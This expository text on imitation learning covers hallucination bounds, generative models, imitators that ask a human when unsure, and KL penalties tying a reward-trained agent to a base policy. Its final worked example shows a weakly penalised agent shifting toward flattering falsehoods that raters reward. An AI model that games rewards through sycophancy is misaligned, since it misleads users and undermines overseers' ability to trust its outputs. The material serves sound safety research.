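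*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the errors made by a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but both openings end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the two openings are equally common, any trigram model gets at least half of the continuations wrong. A neural network computes every prediction from the whole context with one set of parameters, so what it learns from one sentence also changes its predictions in contexts that were not in its training data. This works if the contexts that the network treats alike are in fact followed by similar words.

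Recordings of final answers can also leave out the steps that make an answer easy to imitate. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Such models receive the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP", rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, counted correctly by spelling the word letter by letter, which made its output much longer but kept each step simple.

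### Adversaries, autoencoders and diffusion

In adversarial training, a generator network turns random numbers into outputs, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from the person's outputs. The generator is trained to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator is optimal, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's distribution and the person's, which is the average of their KL divergences from an even mixture of the two. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693.

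Suppose a person does something 1% of the time and the generator never does it, but otherwise matches the person. KL(person‖generator) is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0035. The Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore penalises the generator only slightly for omitting rare behaviours, and in practice adversarial training often loses them, a fault known as mode collapse.

A real discriminator is also imperfect. Taylor and colleagues worried in 2016 that if a discriminator could assess grammar but not content, the generator would learn only grammar. The same problem applies to any other feature the discriminator misses. Text is also difficult because a small change in the generator's parameters usually leaves its choice of word unchanged, so the discriminator's output doesn't directly show which way to adjust them.

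A variational autoencoder pairs a decoder, which turns a hidden code z into an output x, with an encoder, which estimates from x which codes could have produced it. The exact probability of x is a sum over every possible code, which is usually too large to compute, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

ln P(x) ≥ E[ln P(x | z)] − KL(Q(z | x) ‖ P(z)).

Q is the encoder's distribution over codes, and E is the average over codes drawn from Q. The first term measures how accurately the decoder reconstructs the data. The second keeps the codes close to a standard distribution P(z), so that a code drawn at random from P(z) gives a sensible output. The bound gets closer to the true value as the encoder improves. Typical failures are blurred images and text decoders whose output doesn't depend on the code.

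Taylor and colleagues worried that this method could efficiently imitate only "reversible" procedures. For example, suppose a person secretly picks two large prime numbers and writes down their product. A decoder can easily multiply the primes, but the encoder would have to factorise the product, and no known method does that quickly for large enough numbers. An adversarial generator needs no encoder and can in principle use any algorithm, but its discriminator would have to recognise products of two primes. Taylor and colleagues asked whether extra information could make such tasks reversible. In this example it could, because the encoder would not need to factorise if the person also wrote down the primes.

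Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training turns each example x into √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where ε is random noise and a runs from 1 (a clean example) to 0 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy version and the value of a, and learns to predict ε with the smallest squared error. To generate an output, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

With suitable weights, the squared error also gives a bound on ln P(x), so diffusion training penalises a model more for missing rare behaviours than adversarial training does. The main drawback is slow generation, since one output can take dozens of passes through the network. Calculating the exact probability of an output also takes a lot of computation. The method suits pixel values and motor commands, but for text, designers have to replace the noise with something else, such as hiding words.

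Autoregressive models have since become the main method for generating text. Every word of a document gives them a training example with a known answer, and they need no second network. Diffusion and closely related methods have largely replaced adversarial training for images, and robot engineers use them to generate chunks of actions. The older methods are still used as components. Many image systems use a variational autoencoder, trained partly against a discriminator, to compress pictures before a diffusion model works on them. The main methods no longer depend on a discriminator or on reversibility, but an imitator can still learn the form of what people write without the content.

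### Facts seen only once

Suppose an imitator trains on 10,000 statements, and 2,000 of them state facts that appear only once in the set. The Good–Turing estimate, published in 1953, puts the probability that the next statement from the same source will state a new fact at 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

The reason is that if one statement is removed, the other 9,999 lack its fact only if that fact occurs once, which is true for 2,000 of the 10,000 statements. A new statement should therefore contain an unseen fact about 20% of the time. With n statements, a fact of probability p adds, on average, p(1 − p)^n to the total probability of unseen facts, or missing mass, and p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the estimate. These are almost equal for large n.

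Kalai and Vempala combine this estimate with calibration. A generative model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in the source. In this example, a calibrated imitator has to put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. If it can't tell the true ones from the false, and the false ones are far more numerous, almost all of that 20% goes to inventions, which researchers call hallucinations. The formal result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

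hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here m is the once-seen share, n is the number of training statements, and there are at most e^(−s) true statements for every false one. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.062, so the guaranteed rate falls from 20% to about 14% before the other two subtractions. If there are a million falsehoods for every truth, the sparsity term, 3e^(−s)/δ, subtracts only another 0.03 percentage points. With 364 falsehoods per truth, as for birthdays, that term is 0.82, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

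The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world does not change, and the training documents are independent samples from it, with at most one fact in each.
- The training set contains no falsehoods.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training set, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that a statement counts as true in this framework if the source has some chance of producing it. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a correct statement is a hallucination if Wikipedia doesn't contain it. The result therefore carries over easily to imitation, where the source is a person and a hallucination is something that person would never have said.

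Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their bound is useful only with far more data than the 2023 bound. Its sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is 0.90 for 10,000 examples, which is too large to guarantee any errors, but it falls to 0.015 for 100 million. With that many examples and 364 wrong dates per person, a calibrated model must get at least 18% of answers wrong. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so the share of birthdays seen only once is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

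Training on log loss tends to produce calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues compare how often the model and the source produce statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If the frequencies differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by a constant slightly above or below 1, and renormalising, would lower the loss. A flexible model that has reached a minimum of the loss should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

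These results are consistent with Foster and colleagues' bound, which guarantees accurate imitation given enough examples when the model can represent the demonstrator. The bound loosens as the family of policies grows, and arbitrary facts make that family enormous. A model that could represent any assignment of birthdays to 10,000 people would need 365^10,000 policies, so ln|Π| would be about 59,000. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance is then about 11.8, which is uninformative because that distance is never more than 2.

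How much a model must invent therefore depends on the type of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what, where and why appear only once, so a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements of this type. References to articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical need to invent them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. A model imitating a particular person should thus have the most trouble with details such as what that person did last Tuesday, and the least with habits of speech. The theorem does not apply to opinions that can be predicted from the person's other recorded opinions.

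Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models that predict each item only from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As they raised the once-seen share from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the theorem allows the share of invented records to be well below the once-seen share.

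They also trained small language models on artificial biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut invented facts by about 40%, because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts. In two other models, late repetition increased invented facts and early repetition reduced them. Repetition also has a drawback for imitation, because a model may favour the repeated facts over the full range of what it learned.

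### Ways to avoid invention

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which are trained solely to predict text. Their example is a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it is badly calibrated because it never produces most of what its source would.

But giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Under the same assumptions about sparsity and unseen facts, Das and Srivastava prove that any model that assigns probability to statements absent from its training data will hallucinate with high probability. More data alone does not fix this. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to stop saying new things, which would make it a poor substitute for a person in new situations. Kalai and colleagues describe related work that reaches a similar conclusion: for broad classes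 of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is the easiest to dispute. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace it with a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. All other unseen statements remain almost certainly false. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of true to false outputs lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate is as likely to be true as false, that ratio is one discovery per falsehood.

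Suppose the once-seen share is 20%, α is 0.25, β is 0.5, and 40% of the model's new statements fall outside the frontier. If we ignore the error terms, between 3% and 10% of all its outputs would be new and true. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that a higher once-seen share consistently led to more discoveries. For an imitator, the equivalent of a discovery is something the person would have said that isn't in any recording. The number it produces depends on how well the recordings narrow down the candidates.

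### When the imitator cannot do what the person does

An imitator can also lack an ability that the person has. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. The designers would want it to stack slowly, but it would score better on several natural measures of imitation by failing every time.

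Suppose the person succeeds slowly once in a million attempts. If the robot always does the same thing, KL(robot‖person) is the negative logarithm of the person's probability of doing that thing, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

| Robot's policy | KL(robot‖person) | KL(person‖robot) | Chance that both do the same | Accuracy of the best possible discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
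| Always fail | 3.0 nats | Infinite | 5% | 97.5% |
| Always succeed slowly | 13.8 nats | Infinite | 0.0001% | 99.99995% |

Failure is a closer imitation than success on every measure that distinguishes them. The policy with the lowest KL(robot‖person) differs only slightly from always failing. It keeps the person's ratio between the two things the robot can do, so it succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts.

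Reversing the divergence to KL(person‖robot), which corresponds to log loss, does not solve the problem. This divergence is infinite for every policy because the robot never succeeds quickly, so it can't rank the policies. If the model is allowed a small fixed probability of attempting a quick success, the divergence becomes finite, but it is lowest when the robot again fails about 50,000 times for each slow success.

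The order does matter when the imitator can represent only certain shapes of distribution. Suppose a driver passes one metre to the left of a tree half the time and one metre to the right the other half, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres around each path, and the imitator can learn only a single bell curve. With the person first, the best curve is centred on the tree and wide enough to cover both paths, so the imitator comes within half a metre of the tree in 38% of passes. With the imitator first, the best curve covers one path and ignores the other, so the imitator comes that close in 0.6% of passes, the same as the driver. An autoregressive or diffusion model can represent both paths without putting much probability on the space between them.

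Designers generally can't choose the order freely, though. Recordings of the person are enough to reduce KL(person‖imitator), but reducing KL(imitator‖person) requires an estimate of how likely the person would be to do what the imitator does. That estimate has to come from a discriminator, another model or a human judge.

Christiano thought the most obvious response was to give the robot something to maximise. The robot could infer the person's goal, a standing pile, and pursue that, or a rater could score each action for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. Either approach would rank slow stacking above failure. Christiano considered this sensible but still hoped to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own problems. Maximisation also gives up the main safety appeal of imitation, the expectation that the system never does anything the person wouldn't do.

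Changing the recordings can help in some cases. If the robot's motors are slow, the person can operate the robot by remote control, so the demonstrations show slow successes. This doesn't help if the robot is slow because it needs longer to work out where the blocks are. The designers could also leave time out of the recordings and compare only whether the pile stands. The robot could then match the person exactly, but to do so it would have to knock over 5% of its piles.

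Invented facts follow a similar pattern. People who write down someone's date of birth usually know it, and they seldom write that they don't. A model that hasn't learned the date can imitate their confident wording but not their accuracy. "I don't know" would be the better response, but like slow stacking, it is rare in the training data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its log loss on the true date is 5.9. Moving half the probability to "I don't know" raises the loss to 6.6, so training by imitation alone favours guessing.

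Rating the answers helps only if the raters reward admissions of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right had a higher expected score. They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the same guess has an expected score of about −9, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

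## Imitators that ask the person when unsure

Signalling uncertainty is more useful when a person is available to supply the right action. An imitator can send the demonstrator a query, which is a request to choose the action, and learn from the choice. DAgger requires a label for every situation the imitator visits. The methods below ask about only some of those situations, so they need a rule for deciding which.

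### Acting only when all hypotheses agree

Li, Littman and Walsh proposed the strictest version of this idea in 2008, called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. For each input, a KWIK learner either gives an answer or replies "I don't know" and then receives the correct answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate to within a set tolerance, and the number of times it replies "I don't know" must stay below a fixed limit.

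A simple procedure meets these demands if the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner starts with a list of N hypotheses that includes the true one. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far. If they all predict the same action, it takes that action, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If their predictions differ, it asks the demonstrator, and the answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most N − 1 times.

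On Pomerleau's dirt road, "follow the road" and "keep the ditch on the right" both fit the training drive. If a learner kept both hypotheses, they would predict different steering once the van turned round, and a single query to the person would show which was correct.

Avoiding every mistake can take many queries. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so with 1,000 hypotheses it makes at most nine mistakes. The KWIK procedure makes no mistakes but may need 999 queries if each false hypothesis differs from the truth in a single situation, different for each hypothesis.

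Human demonstrators also vary their choices, so a single answer rarely rules out a hypothesis. The learner has to weigh hypotheses by how well they predict the answers, and decide how improbable a hypothesis must become before ignoring it.

### The conservative Bayesian imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives such a rule. The imitator has a list Π of possible models of the demonstrator. Each model π has a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following.

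1. It computes each model's current weight by Bayes' rule. This is the prior weight multiplied by the probabilities the model gave to the demonstrator's answers so far, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1. The imitator's own actions do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of all models at least as likely, itself included.
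3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator.

Suppose h is the history so far and Π_α(h) is the set of kept models. The imitator takes action a by itself with probability min π(a | h), where the minimum is over the models in Π_α(h). It asks the person with the remaining probability, θ(h) = 1 − Σ_a min π(a | h).

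Suppose there are three models of the driver at the gentle bend:

| | Weight | Straight on | Left | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Imitator with α = 0.1 (keeps A and B) | | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Imitator with α = 0.01 (keeps all three) | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |

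A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious. As long as the true model is in the kept set, the imitator is never more likely to take a given action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it. If we also count the actions the demonstrator chooses in response to queries, any action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in control.

### What the theorems guarantee

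Write π^d for the demonstrator's true policy and |A| for the number of actions. The first theorem limits querying:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| × (24/w(π^d) + 12)/α³.

The sum covers all future steps, so the query probability must shrink towards zero, but the theorem does not bound the number of queries. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

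The second theorem is that the true model stays in the kept set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(π^d). The true model can drop out only if the ratio of the total weight of all models to its own weight reaches 1/α. This ratio starts at 1/w(π^d), and its expected value never rises while the demonstrator acts according to the true model. Since the ratio is also non-negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w(π^d).

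The remaining theorems compare whole histories. They assume that the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, and that the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on who chose earlier actions. If the true model stays in the set, the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3), so its average per step goes to zero.

The last theorem concerns events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator. Let p be the probability that an event B happens within t steps when the demonstrator chooses every action. With the imitator running instead, the probability that B happens and the true model stays in the set is at most

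t²s / [ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3))]³, where z = t²s/(27p).

This bound approaches zero as p does, but only as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. Cohen and colleagues chose this form of guarantee because the usual ones assume a limit on how bad an outcome can be. They argue that people keep devastating events very improbable, so an increase from one in a billion to 1% should be much more concerning than one from 1% to 2%.

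Unlike the guarantees for behavioural cloning and DAgger, these theorems assume nothing about how the environment behaves, so it never has to restart and can change at any time. The models in Π may depend on the whole history, so the theorems cover both external and self-induced shift, provided that the demonstrator can still answer and that Π includes a model of what the demonstrator would do in the new conditions.

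### The travel agency example

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agency employee who serves three fussy clients. At each step, the first client asks for a restaurant recommendation with probability 1/4, and the other two with probability 1/16 each. The employee replies with a yes or no for each of four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client and feature, the probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of the employee is a list of these 12 probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models.

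A client leaves if some other list of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's true preferences do. A client who always requires a Michelin star will leave after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator with α = 10^−14 queried the employee an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. About 12,300 of the steps in a run would have contained a request, so the employee handled roughly 4% of the requests. The rule is very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the kept models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client. The imitator used 0.11, which came from a model about four million times less probable than the leading one.

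If all the models start with equal weight, w(π^d) is 1/531,441, and the chance that the true model ever drops out is at most 531,441 × 10^−14, or about 5 × 10^−9. So with probability at least 1 − 5 × 10^−9, the imitator never recommends anything the employee would never recommend.

The query bound is extremely loose. There are 17 actions (16 recommendations and doing nothing), so s = 17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10^42, or about 2 × 10^50. The sum of the cubed query probabilities can't exceed the number of steps, 32,768, and was probably below about 500, judging by the observed number of queries. Even raising α to 1/531,441, where the guarantee about the true model becomes empty, would only reduce the bound to about 3 × 10^25.

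The bound on unlikely events is therefore loose too. Over the 32,768 steps, it falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the employee is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19). In this example, the theorem gives no useful bound for events that are merely very rare. The evidence that the imitator avoids them comes from the 20 runs.

### Limits of the Bayesian approach

All of these results assume realisability, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often infeasible. They hope that if the best approximation in Π rarely causes a certain bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they do not prove this.

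Choosing α is also difficult. α should be a few orders of magnitude below w(π^d), but nobody knows the prior weight of the true model, and the paper gives no general way to estimate it. A larger model list makes realisability more plausible but w(π^d) smaller. Suppose Π contains all programs that run in linear time, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. If the shortest program that reproduces the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long, w(π^d) is about 2^−1000. With α no larger than that, the query bound is at least of the order of 2^4000.

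Letting the demonstrator choose every action at first can help, because it raises the true model's weight before the imitator takes over. This works well if rival models soon make different predictions from the true one, but it does little to eliminate models that differ from the demonstrator only in rare situations.

Computation is the other obstacle. The travel agency imitator can treat the 12 features separately, so it stores only 36 weights instead of 531,441, but nobody knows how to compute the exact weights of all plausible models of a person writing text or driving a car. So far the method has mainly been used in theoretical work, including later proposals to use such an imitator as a base policy.

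### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian inference because it is hard to compute. At each step, their agent receives an input and either acts or queries the demonstrator. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The aim is for this chance to approach the demonstrator's as the number of steps, T, grows, while the share of steps with queries falls to zero.

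Instead of assuming a prior, they assume that knowledge transfers between similar situations. For any inputs x and x′, taking the demonstrator's action for x′ on input x lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1. That range is divided into 10,000 equal intervals, and in each interval one of two actions is safe, independently of the other intervals. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1/40,000 on average. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 intervals and guesses wrongly in about half of the rest, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000, whereas the demonstrator never causes one.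 Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose query rate falls to zero becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator would have avoided.

The result changes if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the demonstrator's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn in proportion to its weight, which keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, it checks whether the demonstrator has taken the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation and asks if not, which limits the harm from each mistake.

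The loss of safety relative to the demonstrator then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require about 100,000 queries if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. With ten features, the average rate would fall to one query per ten steps only after 10^42 steps. The theorem shows that safe learning with occasional help is possible in principle, but a person could not answer this many queries.

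### Stopping when the world's dynamics change

Sometimes nobody can answer while the imitator is running, so it can only stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study this case in *Learning When to Stop*, allowing how the world responds to actions to change arbitrarily between training and use. The learner has ordinary demonstrations from the training environment. It also has recordings of the situations the demonstrator encountered in the new environment, but not of the actions, such as dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands.

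They require that the imitator rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, its expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the demonstrator's over the same steps.

For deterministic policies, their algorithm SeqRejectron first finds the policies that agree with every demonstration. It selects one to act and a small set of others, called validators, to check it. The imitator continues only while every validator proposes the same action as the acting policy. On the dirt road, soon after the van turned round, a validator that follows the road would stop a policy that follows the ditch.

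Using every consistent policy as a validator could make the imitator stop far too often. Goel and colleagues prove that ⌈1/ρ⌉ validators are enough, where ρ is the acceptable share of runs in which the imitator goes past the point where it should have stopped. If an adversary draws a challenger from some distribution over the consistent policies, and the designers draw K validators from the same distribution, all K + 1 policies are interchangeable. The challenger is therefore the first to disagree with the acting policy in at most 1/(K + 1) of runs. A standard result in game theory then implies that some way of choosing validators works against every challenger, including the demonstrator's true policy. For ρ = 0.01, 100 validators are enough, regardless of the length of the runs or the number of policies.

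If the total loss over a run is bounded, the imitator needs on the order of ln|Π|/ε² recordings, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and ε is the permitted error. For a million policies and an error of 1%, this is about 140,000 recordings, before constants and logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues' bound for deterministic demonstrators in an unchanged world is roughly a hundredth of that. The paper also covers stochastic demonstrators, for whom the imitator adds up small disagreements over the run, and its guarantees weaken gradually when no policy in the class matches the demonstrator exactly.

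These guarantees do not limit how often the imitator stops in the new environment, so it might stop at the first step of every run. They also do not count any harm that occurs after it stops, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. They apply only if someone has noticed the change and recorded the demonstrator in the new conditions.

### Practical query triggers and their tests

Some robotics researchers train a neural network to estimate when to ask the expert. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) describes SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts whether the driving network's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert takes over. Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert. After behavioural cloning alone, the driving network could not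 complete the test tracks reliably. With the expert taking over when needed, the car completed them without leaving the track, and the expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of further training, the driving network drove perfectly by itself. A person could not take over for a fraction of a second at a time as the program could, but training the second network to predict errors one second ahead gave a similar trend.

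EnsembleDAgger (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same data. The imitator acts only if the networks' proposed actions have low variance and their average is close to the expert's action. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the expert supplies an action at every step, which avoids delays at handover but doesn't save the expert any time.

Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. The variance condition let the imitator act mainly near recorded situations, whereas the closeness condition also let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where it happened to agree with the expert. In a simulated running task with five networks, the variance condition produced a better imitator for the same loss of performance during training. Menda and colleagues acknowledged that familiar situations are not always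 safe, because some tasks require the expert to pass close to danger regularly.

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a second trigger. It estimates the probability that the robot will complete its task from the current situation, and the robot asks for help when this probability is low or when the variance among its networks is high. The user chooses roughly how often the robot may ask, and the software sets the thresholds to match. In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The last column shows the results when a person was available to take over.

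| Method | What starts a handover | Successes alone | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted error | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted error, with longer handovers | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | The person watches and decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, variance only | Disagreement among networks | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
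| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Low estimated chance of success | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Either | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

LazyDAgger failed in nine of 20 runs even though a person was available to help. No run failed when the person decided when to step in, so LazyDAgger probably failed because it handed over control too late, took it back too soon or never handed it over. ThriftyDAgger's success in all 20 runs is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

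Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session on average, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger and 3.0 for SafeDAgger. They also averaged 5.1 with HG-DAgger, for which the participants watched the robots continuously and did not play the game. On a real surgical robot threading a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs alone and all 15 with help. All of these tests used the task the robots had trained on, so they mainly measure protection against self-induced shift.

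### Confident errors outside the data

A trigger misses an error if the imitator is wrong but the quantity the trigger measures looks normal. This can happen with an ensemble because networks trained on the same recordings can share a mistake. On the dirt road, ten networks might all have learned to follow the ditch, and their outputs would then match on the way back. The KWIK procedure would keep the alternative hypothesis, but an ensemble contains only the hypotheses that training happened to produce.

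Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show such a miss in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the human supervisor saw a need to intervene, but the variance among the networks stayed below the threshold for a query. The variance also prompted an unnecessary query at a curve the imitator could already handle. The researchers' own trigger learns from earlier interventions to predict when a person would step in, and they report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. This trigger still has to extrapolate to situations unlike those in which people have intervened.

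SafeDAgger's trigger is also limited by its input. It receives the driving network's internal features instead of the camera image, so it can't distinguish the road from the ditch if those features don't. Zhang and Cho expected the trigger to cope better with unfamiliar situations than the driving network, since it has separate training examples and an easier task. But the frames it marked as unsafe mostly seemed to show other cars or sharp curves, which gives little reason to expect it to detect a different kind of hazard. ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success is also unreliable far from its training data, as Hoque and colleagues recognise, so in new situations ThriftyDAgger depends on the variance trigger.

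*Reward-DAgger* (2026) decides when to ask for help by using a general-purpose model to estimate a robot's progress on a task. This model does not necessarily make mistakes in the same situations as the imitator, though it can make mistakes in others. According to the paper, the imitator learns only from human corrections, even when the task changes, so a wrong progress estimate does not teach it a wrong action. But a missed request for help can still lead to an accident during use.

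Plaut and colleagues' distance check does not depend on the imitator's confidence, but it fails if two situations look similar but require different actions. For example, a child stepping out from behind a parked car may change a camera image only slightly. Their assumption about similar situations excludes such cases unless the chosen features separate them.

The conservative Bayesian imitator is protected against confident errors only if its list of models includes the true one. Suppose the travel agency employee always recommends a Michelin star to one client from Monday to Friday and never at the weekend. None of the 531,441 models depends on the day. The average frequency is 5/7, so the imitator would settle on the closest available value, 2/3, after roughly 110 answers about that client. It would then leave out the star in a third of its weekday recommendations. Once the kept set contained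 only one model, the imitator would never query the employee again, and it could not correct the mistake because it learns only from the employee's answers.

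## Using an imitator to limit a reward-trained agent

Even a perfect imitator does a task only as well as the person it imitates. Designers who want better results can train an agent to maximise a reward. But the reward usually leaves out some of what they care about, so the agent may find a strategy they would never accept. A common compromise is to penalise the agent for departing from a "base policy", which is an imitator of trusted people.

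### The penalty and the policy it favours

Write π₀ for the base policy, π for the agent's policy and r(x) for the reward for a complete output x, such as a reply to a question. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the agent's outputs and β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. The agent comes first in this divergence, whereas log loss puts the person first. An output that the agent produces often and the base policy rarely is therefore expensive, and one that the base policy never produces has an infinite price.

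Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises J:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rewrite the objective as J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. In Bayesian terms, the base policy is the prior and the reward acts as evidence.

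Suppose a base policy gives an ordinary reply to a question 89.9% of the time, a better one 10% of the time and a flattering falsehood 0.1% of the time. The raters liked flattery, so these replies earn rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 respectively.

| β | Ordinary reply | Better reply | Flattering falsehood | KL from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0 |
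| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 41.4% | 8.3% | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 3.2% | 19.2% | 77.6% | 5.2 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.9 |

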